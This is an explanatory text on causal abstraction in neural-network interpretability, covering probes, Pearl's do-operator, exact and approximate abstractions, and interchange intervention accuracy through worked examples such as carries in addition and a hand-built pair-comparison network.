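# Causal abstraction: testing by intervention what a neural network computes

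## What it takes to show that a network uses a variable

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model, such as a short algorithm, correctly describes how a more detailed one, such as a neural network, works. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain why networks produce the outputs they do, use the theory to test whether an algorithm describes a network. They change the network's internal state in the middle of a run and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

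Suppose a language model completes "27 + 64 =" with "91". A child doing this sum on paper adds 7 and 4, writes down 1, carries 1 to the tens column and adds it to 2 and 6. Does the model also compute a carry?

The correct answer doesn't show whether the network computes a carry, because there are other ways to get 91. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes two parallel paths in a Claude model adding 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other computes its exact last digit. If one such path puts 27 + 64 somewhere from 88 to 97 and the other fixes the last digit at 1, only 91 remains, and neither path needs a carry. Asking the model doesn't settle the question, because when a user asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. *Language Models Use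 Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, proposes that three mid-sized language models use another method, storing numbers as points on a helix and adding by rotation. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes an addition module that computes the sum modulo 2, 5, 10 and so on in parallel.

Someone who suspects that the network uses a carry can look for it in the hidden states, the lists of numbers that one stage of the computation passes to the next. They might then make one of three claims, each harder to support than the last. The *information claim* is that a hidden state alone is enough to tell whether the units digits add up to ten or more. The *influence claim* is that changing this state changes the output. The *role claim* is that the state depends on the units digits and affects the tens digit of the answer, as the carry does in the algorithm. Switching the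 carry from 1 to 0 during "27 + 64 =" should then change only the tens digit, giving 81 instead of 91, and switching it from 0 to 1 during "21 + 64 =" should give 95 instead of 85.

To show that a network uses a variable, an intervention must change the output in the way the variable's role predicts. A different answer is not enough, because almost any network will answer differently if enough of a hidden state is overwritten with zeros, whether or not it computes a variable such as a carry. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A change to gibberish or "Paris" would have shown only that the features influence the answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, applies the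 same standard: intervening on the algorithm's variable must have the same effect as intervening on the part of the network that supposedly implements it.

### Hidden states, and what a probe can read from them

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, numbers or single digits, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings information to each token position from other positions (only from earlier ones in a model that writes from left to right), and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The layer adds its results to each incoming vector.

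A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe the hidden states above each token as a processing stream that the layers read from and write to. We can therefore specify where a carry might be by giving a layer and a position. The last token of the prompt is an obvious place to look because the model predicts the first token of its answer from the hidden state there. The carry could also arise earlier, at the position of the second number, and attention could then move it to later positions.

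To find out what a hidden state contains, researchers train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts some property of the text from the hidden state. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, did this for carries in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. For each layer, Yan trained linear probes, which predict from weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state, on the last token of three-digit addition problems. Half of the problems in each dataset had a carry at the column being tested, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy began to rise around layer 14 and was close to 100% by layer 19 for the units, tens and hundreds.

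That is strong evidence for the information claim. *Information* here has an exact meaning, and the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains that training a probe amounts to estimating it. The mutual information between a property Z and the hidden state h is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the hidden state and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With carries in half the sums, H(Z) is one bit. A probe's expected loss cannot fall below H(Z | h), so a probe with an expected loss of 0.1 bits guarantees that the state holds at least 0.9 bits about the carry.

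But the input already determines the carry, so any state that preserves the digits 7 and 4 holds the full bit, whether or not the network ever adds them. Restricting the probe to weighted sums does not solve this, at least for this variable. Suppose the hidden state stores the two units digits along separate directions. A linear probe can then do the addition itself, by giving each digit a weight of 1, and output a carry whenever the total exceeds 9.5.

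Yan's curves fit a network that computes carries between layers 14 and 19, but they also fit one in which attention only moves the digits to the last position at that depth. Probes for the whole sum became accurate at about the same layers, so the carry may be decodable there only because the sum and the numbers that produce it are. Yan takes the results to favour computation over memorisation, but concedes that they do not show that the model executes a human-defined algorithm.

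Millière and Buckner compare decoding a variable from a network to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. The problem also arises in practice. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could decode carries from the open model Olmo-3-7B but could not reliably control its answers by changing the states that held them.

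### Causal models and the do-operator

A probe looks at a state and never touches it. To say what the state does, one needs a causal model: a set of variables, with a function for each that computes its value from other variables. Two variables are enough to show how this differs from a set of correlations. Keep the tens digits of the sum at 2 and 6, let the units digits vary, and let C be the carry and T the tens digit of the answer. The function for C returns 1 if the units digits add up to ten or more and 0 otherwise. The function for T is

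T = (2 + 6 + C) mod 10,

so T is 9 with a carry and 8 without one.

For an observer the two variables are interchangeable. Whoever sees T = 8 can infer C = 0, and whoever sees C = 0 can infer T = 8. An intervention brings out the direction. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator writes it down: do(C = 0) means discarding the function for C, putting the constant 0 in its place, and leaving the function for T alone. T then comes out as 8 even for 27 + 64. Under do(T = 8), by contrast, T no longer depends on C, and C stays whatever the units digits make it. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 55 produce no carry. With every pair equally likely,

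P(C = 0 | T = 8) = 1, but P(C = 0 | do(T = 8)) = 0.55.

A probe can only yield quantities like the one on the left. A hard intervention replaces functions with constants, as do(C = 0) does. Other interventions can, for example, replace a variable's function with a different function instead of a constant, but hard interventions are the basic case.

A neural network is a causal model in which every variable and function is known. The variables are the activations of its neurons. In a simple network, the function for each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and applies a fixed rule such as ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero. Attention makes the functions in a transformer more complicated, but they are just as explicit. Running the network on an input computes the variables one after another. Pausing the run after layer 15, overwriting a hidden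 state and then running the later layers exactly fits the definition of a hard intervention.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts neural networks with brains, the weather and economies, whose small-scale variables no one can measure or set nearly as precisely. A neuroscientist records from a small share of the cells in a human brain, and can rarely change one without disturbing its neighbours. When a network's weights are available, only computing power limits which of its variables a researcher can measure and set.

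Full access to a network does not by itself produce an explanation. The weights in one sense already contain every causal fact about the network, but nobody can find "carry" by reading them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) opens with a thought experiment about unlimited access to brains, and notes that many have argued even this would leave scientists far from understanding thought. An explanation also needs a link between two causal models, the algorithm with its single variable C and the network with its thousands of activations. The theory calls this link abstraction.

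### Three criteria for representation

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked what makes an internal state a representation of something, and their answers correspond to the claims about the carry. Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) draws three criteria from that literature and turns them into tests for language models. Harding divides the network at a hidden state, which the layers below produce and the layers above turn into an output. The pattern of hidden states across a task's inputs represents a property if it bears information about the property, the network uses that information to perform the task, and the state could in principle misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

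A successful probe shows that the information criterion is met, but showing that the network uses the information requires an intervention. Harding asks for one that makes the state less informative about the property for every probe that plausibly stands in for how the later layers read it, while probes for all other properties keep their predictions. If the network uses the information, its output should then get worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with 99% probability on "is" and 1% on "are". If removing the information about singular and plural leads to an even split, the network was using it. If the result is instead 99% "was" and 1% "were", the output may be worse, but the model still strongly favors the singular verb, so the intervention has changed something else. For the carry, the expected damage is that the model splits its probability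 between 81 and 91.

The misrepresentation criterion is needed because a good explanation should cover a network's failures as well as its successes. Suppose the model answers 81 when the correct sum is 91. It may have made this error because a hidden state encodes "no carry" when there is a carry. Harding's test is to push that state towards "carry", leave the rest of the network alone, and see whether the answer changes to 91.

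Errors alone cannot show that a network uses a variable. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) interprets a digit that is one too low as a lost carry and a digit that is one too high as an invented one, assuming that the model otherwise adds each column correctly. But a model that computes no carry, only a rough estimate of the sum and its exact last digit, would make the same kind of error. If it estimates that the sum is between 76 and 85 and computes a last digit of 1, it also answers 81, the only number in that range that ends in 1.

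*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions close to Harding's on information and use but drops misrepresentation as a criterion. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so a list meant for diagnosing representations can omit the misrepresentation criterion. Geiger and colleagues keep the criterion but see a difficulty. If a network misses the carry on a few inputs, some algorithm with an odd carry rule describes it perfectly, and by that rule the network has made no mistake. Saying that the network misrepresents the carry means preferring the ordinary rule even though it fits slightly worse, perhaps because it is simpler and predicts more, or because the larger system treats the odd cases as errors and tends to correct them.

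Observation can show that a network's state carries information about a property, but intervention is needed to show that the network uses that information or misrepresents the property. A drop in performance after an ablation is not enough to show that the state plays the role of a variable. Harding describes another intervention that comes closer, in which the experimenter pushes the state towards any chosen value of the property, true or false, and compares the output with what a proposed explanation predicts. She presents this method as compatible with causal abstraction.

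All of these tests depend on changing one property and leaving the rest alone, but no experiment can check that completely. Every other property that the state might hold needs its own probe, and some may match no human concept. The state that holds a carry may also hold the digits and a rough estimate of the sum. An intervention aimed at the carry can disturb these, or create a hidden state that no input would produce, and the answer may still change from 91 to 81. Which interventions, under which conditions, justify the claim that a hidden state plays the carry's role?

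## When a simple causal model is an abstraction of a network

Causal abstraction uses a single equation to define when a hidden state plays the role of the carry. Nobody can check this equation by hand for a language model with thousands of neurons in every layer, but in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues describe a network small enough for a reader to check every case.

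### A network that compares pairs

The network sees two pairs of objects and must answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs, and no otherwise. For example, the answer is yes for two diamonds followed by two smiley faces, and also for a diamond and a square followed by a smiling and a frowning face. The answer is no for two diamonds followed by two different faces. Psychologists use versions of this task to test abstract thought because it requires judging a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while pigeons and other primates have not shown that they can.

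An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Let each of the inputs A₁ to A₄ be 0 or 1, and let M (for "match") be the answer. The algorithm then has three functions:

B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

M = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0.

The network has thirteen variables: four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Geiger and colleagues chose the weights by hand, instead of training the network, so that it would carry out this algorithm. The table gives each neuron's function and the algorithm variable it belongs to.

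| Neuron | Function | Variable in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | B₁, together with h₂ |
| h₂ | ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | B₁, together with h₁ |
| h₃ | ReLU(x₃ − x₄) | B₂, together with h₄ |
| h₄ | ReLU(x₄ − x₃) | B₂, together with h₃ |
| g₁ | ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) | none |
| g₂ | ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂) | none |
| g₃ | ReLU(h₁ + h₂) | none |
| g₄ | ReLU(h₃ + h₄) | none |
| y | ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄) | M |

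Because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, at most one of h₁ and h₂ is positive on any input, and their sum is the distance between x₁ and x₂. With inputs of 0 and 1, this sum is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it does not. The sum of h₃ and h₄ does the same for the second pair. An output of zero means yes, and a positive output means no. Only four cases are possible:

| First pair | Second pair | g₁ + g₂ | g₃ + g₄ | y | Answer |
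|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| same | different | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| different | same | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 0 | 2 | 0 | yes |

The weights for g₃ and g₄ should be −0.99, even where they are listed as +0.99. With plus signs, the output for two unequal pairs would be 1.98, and the network would wrongly answer no.

On inputs of 0 and 1, the network would also work without g₃ and g₄. They are needed in a larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction*, where Geiger and colleagues encode each shape as two numbers. A square and a pentagon are about 1.58 apart, while a triangle and a pentagon are about 1.30 apart. The shapes in each pair differ, so the answer should be yes, but the two distances differ by 0.28, and that alone would produce a no. The network uses g₃ and g₄ to subtract almost all of both distances, which pushes the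 total below zero, and ReLU turns it into a yes.

### Two routes to the same state

To compare the models, we need a map τ that converts states of the network into states of the algorithm. It takes the values of all thirteen network variables and returns values for the algorithm's seven variables. τ copies the inputs and ignores g₁ to g₄. It returns B₁ = 1 if (h₁, h₂) is (0, 0), and B₁ = 0 if it is (1, 0) or (0, 1). The same rule gives B₂ from (h₃, h₄). M is 1 if y is zero and 0 if y is positive.

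We also need a map, ω, for interventions. For example, it turns "set (h₃, h₄) to (0, 1)" into do(B₂ = 0). Choosing an input also counts as an intervention, and ω leaves it unchanged.

Write L for the network, H for the algorithm, and L_i for the network after an intervention i. Solve(L_i) means running that altered network and listing the values of all its variables. The algorithm is an *exact transformation* of the network if

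τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and convert the result. On the right, we convert the intervention, apply it to the algorithm and run that. Both routes must end in the same state of the algorithm.

For the input (0, 1, 1, 1), the first pair differs and the second matches. The first hidden layer is (0, 1, 0, 0) and the output is 0.01, which means no. If we overwrite (h₃, h₄) with (0, 1), as if the second pair differed too, then g₁ and g₂ are 0, g₃ and g₄ are 1, and the output is ReLU(−1.98) = 0, which means yes. Converting this state gives B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0 and M = 1. The algorithm ends in the same state under do(B₂ = 0), even though A₃ and A₄ are still equal.

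The table of four cases covers every intervention on B₁, on B₂ or on both, because after the first hidden layer the network uses only the sums h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄. Each sum is 0 when τ assigns 1 to the corresponding variable, and 1 when τ assigns 0. This is true whether an input produced the hidden values or an experimenter set them.

If ω covered only choices of input, the equation would require only that the network give the right answers and that τ find the right values of B₁ and B₂ in ordinary runs. For the hidden variables, that is just the information claim. Neuron g₃ is 0 whenever the first pair matches and 1 whenever it does not, so a probe could decode B₁ from it perfectly. It also influences the output. If only the second pair differs, setting g₃ to 1 changes the answer from no to yes. But if both pairs match, setting g₃ to 1 gives ReLU(−0.99) = 0, and the network still answers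 yes, while the algorithm answers no under do(B₁ = 0). So g₃ satisfies both the information claim and the influence claim, but it does not play the role of B₁.

The equation can also distinguish between algorithms that give identical answers. When each input is 0 or 1, the right answer is yes exactly when the number of ones is even. An algorithm that compared A₁ with A₃ and A₂ with A₄, then compared the results, would therefore be right on all 16 inputs. But it does not describe this network. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both leave every hidden neuron at zero, but A₁ equals A₃ only in the first, so no rule can compute from the hidden neurons whether A₁ equals A₃.

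The definition requires the maps to give every state of the algorithm, and every intervention on it under study, at least one counterpart in the network. Otherwise, a researcher could leave out any interventions on the algorithm that the network fails to match. The map ω must also preserve inclusion. If one network intervention does everything another does and more, the same must hold for their counterparts in the algorithm.

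The maps τ and ω don't have to cover everything in the network. Geiger and colleagues state the rule for B₁ more briefly, as a check on whether h₁ and h₂ are equal. On inputs of 0 and 1, this gives the same result as the longer rule, because the only equal values that occur are (0, 0). No input produces (1, 1), which the later layers treat as a distance of 2. If someone sets (h₁, h₂) to (1, 1) while the second pair matches, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means no. The brief rule would count both pairs as the same and predict a yes. The abstraction holds only if τ and ω leave out such values, and Geiger and colleagues do limit it to interventions that reflect what happens in the network on actual inputs.

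### From cholesterol to neural networks

The equation predates its use on neural networks. Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, traces it to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein et al., 2017), which introduced exact transformations to determine when two causal models of the same system are consistent. Its motivating example was a model in which total cholesterol affects heart disease. Experiments seemed to show that raising total cholesterol both increases and decreases the risk, because total cholesterol combines two types, LDL and HDL, with different effects.

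Suppose LDL increases the risk of heart disease and HDL reduces it, and one treatment raises LDL by 20 points while another raises HDL by 20 points. ω maps both treatments to the same intervention on the simple model, "raise total cholesterol by 20", so the right-hand side of the equation is the same for both. The left-hand side differs, because the first treatment leads to more heart disease and the second to less. No function from total cholesterol to heart disease can satisfy the equation for both treatments, so total cholesterol is the wrong variable for this purpose. A supposed carry in a language model could fail in the same way if two hidden states that both count as "carry" had different effects on the answer.

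Rubenstein and colleagues required only that some suitable ω exist. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019), Beckers and Halpern proposed a series of increasingly strict definitions. One of these, constructive abstraction, simplifies a system by treating separate groups of detailed variables as single macrovariables, as a weather model might do with the temperatures at many points in a region. Beckers and Halpern gave examples of exact transformations that are not constructive abstractions. *Approximate Causal Abstractions* (2019), which they wrote with Eberhardt, extends the theory to simple models that are only roughly right.

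*Causal Abstraction*, whose final version appeared in 2025, adapts this work to neural networks. Geiger and colleagues leave out probability because the networks they study are deterministic. They allow the maps to leave some network states unmapped, as the pair-comparison network requires. Their largest change is to broaden the definition of intervention to cover variables that share neurons.

### Dropping variables, merging variables and merging values

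A constructive abstraction starts with an alignment, which assigns a group of network variables to each variable of the algorithm and gives a rule for converting the group's values into a value of that variable. Groups cannot overlap, and some network variables may belong to no group. The alignment determines both τ, which converts a state by applying each group's rule separately, and ω, which gives a counterpart only to interventions that set whole groups. For example, if h₁ and h₂ form the group for B₁, setting both can correspond to an intervention on B₁, but setting h₁ alone cannot.

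Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment combines three operations, which they call marginalization, variable merge and value merge. Together, these operations turn the pair-comparison network into its algorithm.

Marginalization drops variables and connects their causes directly to their effects. Dropping g₁ to g₄ leaves nine variables, with a longer function for the output:

y = ReLU(|h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄| − 0.99(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄)).

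A variable merge then combines h₁ and h₂ into one variable, and h₃ and h₄ into another. That leaves seven variables, as many as the algorithm has. On inputs of 0 and 1, each merged variable can be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). A value merge treats (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same value, "different".

This last operation discards which of the two inputs was larger. That doesn't affect the output, which depends only on the sum of the two neurons, and the sum is 1 in both cases. The philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird shows why one might want to merge values. If someone has trained the bird to peck at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. The variable that explains the pecking has the values "red" and "not red".

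A value merge can also go too far, and this happens in an example that Geiger and colleagues use to illustrate the three operations. A small network computes the larger of two positive numbers p and q as

½(ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p) + ReLU(p + q)).

They drop the neuron for p + q, merge the other two, and reduce the merged variable to a yes-or-no value for whether p is at least as large as q. The simplified model then outputs p for yes and q for no, which is correct on every run without an intervention. When the network runs on p = 3 and q = 1, the merged neurons hold (2, 0). If they are overwritten with (5, 0), their values for p = 7 and q = 2, the network outputs ½(5 + 0 + 4) = 4.5. The simplified model still outputs 3, because the yes-or-no value is still yes.

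Geiger and colleagues present the simplified model as a constructive abstraction, but it does not satisfy the equation, because the network also uses the size of the difference that the merge discards. Testing the simplified model only on ordinary inputs would never reveal this mistake.

### Variables that share neurons

In a trained network, a variable often has no neurons of its own. Each neuron may contribute to several concepts, and each concept may be spread over many neurons. Constructive abstraction cannot handle this directly, because it allows each neuron to belong to only one group.

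Geiger and colleagues show the difficulty with a model that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The natural algorithm passes on a copy of each input and checks whether the copies add up to 2. But the model has two neurons that store the inputs in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees:

n₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

n₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

Here, 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. The output function undoes the rotation before it adds the two values, so the output is 1 if

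1.28n₁ + 0.60n₂ = 2,

up to rounding, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose we assign n₁ to the copy of x₁. We can read the copy off n₁ because n₁ has a different value for each of the four inputs: 0, 0.34, 0.94 or 1.28. Intervening is harder. On the input (0, 1), the neurons hold (0.34, 0.94), and changing the copy of x₁ to 1 should make the output 1. On inputs where x₁ is 1, n₁ is either 0.94 or 1.28, but replacing 0.34 with either value makes the sum 1.77 or 2.20, and the output stays at 0 in both cases. Assigning both neurons to the copy of x₁ does not help, because that leaves none for the copy of x₂.

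The intervention that works changes the state from (0.34, 0.94) to (1.28, 0.60), altering both neurons at once. In general, setting the copy of x₁ to a value c means replacing (n₁, n₂) with

(n₁, n₂) + (c − p)(0.94, −0.34), where p = 0.94n₁ − 0.34n₂.

The number p is the current value of the copy. The operation moves the state along one direction until the copy equals c, without changing the copy of x₂. In this example, p is 0 and c is 1, so n₂ drops by 0.34 whatever its starting value.

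This operation modifies whatever the existing functions compute. It is therefore no longer a hard intervention, which would fix n₂ to a constant, and not quite a soft intervention, which replaces a variable's function with another chosen in advance. Geiger and colleagues call an operation that turns old functions into new ones an *interventional*.

Taken without restrictions, interventionals are too permissive. One of them flips a variable between 0 and 1. Applied twice, it restores the original model, so it cannot amount to setting a variable to a value. Hard interventions follow two rules that flipping does not respect as a whole:

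- When two interventions set different variables, their order makes no difference.
- When two interventions set the same variable, the later one wins and the earlier one leaves no trace.

A set of interventionals that behaves like hard interventions in these respects is an *intervention algebra*. Setting individual digits of a number is a simple example. Changing the units digit of 274 to 9 and the tens digit to 1 gives 219 in either order. Setting the units digit to 9 and then to 5 has the same effect as just setting it to 5. The number may be a single variable in the original model, but these operations treat each digit as a separate variable. Geiger and colleagues show that every intervention algebra matches the hard interventions on some set of variables, even if none of those variables appear in the original model.

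An *alignment map*, an invertible function that re-describes a hidden state in new coordinates, provides such variables. We intervene on a coordinate by applying the map, setting the coordinate to the desired value, and applying the inverse to return to neuron values. Re-describing a whole model this way is called a *bijective translation*, and it loses no information because the inverse recovers the original state. Geiger and colleagues prove that the translated model is always an exact transformation of the original. The interventionals that correspond to setting the translated model's variables automatically form an intervention algebra.

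For the tilted model, the alignment map is a rotation that undoes the 20-degree tilt. In the new coordinates, one variable equals x₁, the other equals x₂, and the output is 1 if they add up to 2. It is then trivial to assign each copy its own variable.

An algorithm describes a network with distributed codes if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the network. Geiger and colleagues propose this as a general account of what it takes for any system, including a brain, to implement a computation.

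When researchers trained a network on the pair-comparison task instead of choosing its weights by hand, they could not find groups of neurons that matched the algorithm, but they did find a match after learning a rotation of a hidden layer. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode concepts in linear subspaces of their hidden states. If it is true, rotations should always be enough. Geiger and colleagues prefer not to build that assumption into the theory, so they allow any invertible map. Researchers disagree about whether every such map should count as revealing an algorithm.

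Lorenz and Tull (2026) write in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that researchers have not agreed on which of the related definitions suits which situation. They unify the definitions using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how processes compose. In their account, a model can be used to answer queries, such as what the output will be after a given intervention, and an abstraction is a consistent way of converting between the queries of two models. Exact transformations, constructive abstractions and abstractions of distributed codes are all special cases of this definition.

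Lorenz and Tull also propose a stricter version, in which individual functions of the algorithm must correspond to particular parts of the network. The equation above does not require this, because it compares only the states that the two models end up in. Lorenz and Tull leave for future work the question of how often typical abstractions would meet the stricter standard.

### Abstraction by degrees

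An exact transformation either holds or fails. A single exception among a million interventions is enough to break it, and a trained network will almost always have exceptions. *Approximate abstraction* replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. Geiger and colleagues write it as

S_{i∼P}[Sim(τ(Solve(L_i)), Solve(H_ω(i)))].

The two states inside the brackets are the two sides of the exact equation. Sim measures how far apart or how similar they are, P is the probability of each intervention, and S summarizes the results, for example as an average. A researcher can call the algorithm an approximate abstraction if the score meets a chosen standard.

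One of their examples measures the error from ignoring the carry in addition. The detailed model adds whole numbers, and τ keeps only the last digit of each number. The simple model adds the last digits but doesn't reduce the sum to a single digit. For 21 + 64, the detailed model gives 85, which τ turns into 5, and the simple model also gives 5. For 27 + 64, the detailed model gives 91, which τ turns into 1, while the simple model adds 7 and 4 and gets 11. The gap is 10 whenever there is a carry and 0 otherwise. Since 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits produce a carry, the average gap over all 100 pairs is 4.5.

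Other summaries of the same comparison give quite different impressions. The two routes agree on 55% of the pairs. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern use the largest gap over all interventions, which is 10 here and would still be 10 if only one pair in a thousand had a gap that large. Geiger and colleagues do not think any one measure is right for every purpose. An explanation may have to be perfectly faithful on some range of inputs where safety is at stake, while a good average may be enough elsewhere.

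The choice of P can matter as much as the choice of summary. If P contains only ordinary inputs, the simplified model that picks the larger of two numbers gets a perfect score for its outputs. It fails only when P includes interventions that overwrite the hidden neurons with values from other inputs.

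## Testing an abstraction by exchanging internal states between inputs

To check the abstraction equation on a trained network, a researcher has to choose interventions and work out what each one should do. The standard choice is the interchange intervention, which Geiger, Richardson and Potts introduced in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020). It copies part of the network's internal state from a run on one input into a run on another. To test whether some neurons play the role of a variable, we do the following:

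1. Run the network on one input, the source, and store the values of those neurons.
2. Run the network on another input, the base. When the run reaches the neurons, overwrite them with the stored values and let the later layers finish.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm: compute the variable on the source, then run the algorithm on the base with the variable set to that value.
4. Compare the two outputs.

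Geiger's *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability* applies this test to the carry in addition. The base input is 17 + 25, which has a carry, and the source input is 30 + 47, which has none. Replacing the base's carry with the source's changes the algorithm's answer from 42 to 32. If a hidden state plays the carry's role in the network, replacing it with the corresponding state from the source should also change the network's answer to 32. An answer of 77 would mean that the swap transferred the whole source problem, not just the carry. If the answer stays at 42, the later layers either get the carry from somewhere else or do not use one.

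Researchers also copy states between runs in activation patching, but usually without an algorithm that predicts the result.

### A swap on the pair-comparison network

In the hand-built network that compares two pairs, the neurons h₁ and h₂ belong to B₁, which records whether the first pair matches. Take (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source:

| Run | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | y | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
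|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no | no |
| Source alone | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no | no |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Base with h₁ and h₃ from the source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no | yes |

Only the second pair differs in the base input, and only the first differs in the source input. Copying h₁ and h₂ from the source into the base makes the later layers compute as if both pairs differ, so the answer becomes yes. Neither input gives a yes by itself, so the swap cannot have just transferred the source's answer.

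The last row tests a wrong alignment, which assigns h₁ and h₃ to B₁. The algorithm's prediction is unchanged, because the hypothesis is still that we have copied B₁. But the swap also deletes the difference in the second pair. The hidden layer ends up exactly as it was on the source, and the network answers no.

### Why the values come from real inputs

When we copy h₁ and h₂ from a source input, we can run the algorithm on that input to see what B₁ is, and so whether the copied values should mean "same" or "different". If we instead set h₁ and h₂ to arbitrary numbers, such as 0.3 and 5, we would have to decide which of the two they mean before we could predict anything.

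In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues therefore leave hidden values undefined if no input produces them. Once a researcher has matched the inputs and outputs of the two models, the only remaining choice is which neurons belong to which variable, and the algorithm determines the rest of the alignment.

We can rule out an alignment without swapping anything if it gives contradictory labels to the same hidden state. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) both leave h₁ and h₃ at zero, but the first pair matches only in (0, 0, 0, 0), so the wrong alignment would label the same hidden values both "same" and "different". This check is little help in a language model, because two prompts will rarely produce exactly the same hidden state.

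Each copied value comes from a real run, but there may be no input that produces it together with the rest of the base's state. This can't happen when we copy h₁ and h₂, because each resulting state is one that some input produces. It can happen in a larger network, and the swap may then change the output through a route that ordinary runs never use.

### Interchange intervention accuracy and what inflates it

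Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which network and algorithm give the same output:

IIA = (swaps with matching outputs) / (all swaps tested).

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a special case of approximate abstraction in which similarity is 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and these scores are averaged. If every input serves as its own source, the swaps change nothing, and IIA is the rate at which the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

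In the pair-comparison network, a swap that does nothing scores an IIA of 50%, so a score of 50% does not indicate partial success. The network's 16 inputs form 256 ordered pairs of base and source. In 128 of these, base and source have the same value of B₁, so the algorithm predicts no change, and a swap that does nothing counts as correct. The following table compares several interventions that someone might mistake for an intervention on B₁.

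| Intervention | All 256 pairs | 128 pairs where the answer should change | 128 pairs where it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy h₁ and h₂ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copy g₃ | 62.5% | 25% | 100% |
| Copy h₁ and h₃ | 57% | 50% | 64% |
| Do nothing | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Always reverse the answer | 50% | 100% | 0% |

A probe can read B₁ perfectly from g₃, and g₃ affects the output, yet g₃'s IIA is only 12.5 points above that of a swap that does nothing. The wrong alignment also scores above 50%. Scoring only the pairs where the answer should change detects the swap that does nothing, but gives a perfect score to an intervention that reverses every answer. It is therefore safest to report separate scores for pairs where the answer should change and pairs where it should not.

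The IIA of a swap that has no effect depends on the task and on how researchers choose the pairs of inputs. If all pairs of units digits are equally likely, two random sums have the same carry 50.5% of the time. If a variable is 1 on only a tenth of inputs, two random inputs share its value 82% of the time, so a swap that has no effect can reach an IIA of 82%.

The baseline is much lower if the variable has many values. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate the method with a network that adds three digits. Their algorithm computes x + y and then adds z. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, replacing the base's x + y with the source's should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Two random inputs have the same x + y only 6.7% of the time, so the output without a swap rarely matches the expected one.

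A probe would be badly misleading in another version of this network. Its three hidden neurons hold x + y, x + y + z and z, but only the neuron for x + y + z feeds into the output. A probe reads x + y perfectly from the first neuron, yet swapping that neuron's value leaves the answer at 6 instead of changing it to 12. Over all pairs, the IIA would be 6.7%.

### Swaps from several sources

An algorithm with two intermediate variables also predicts what happens when we change both at once. To test this, we take each variable's value from a different source input. In the adding network, we could run (1, 2, 3) with x + y from (4, 5, 6) and z from (7, 8, 9), and the answer should be 9 + 9 = 18.

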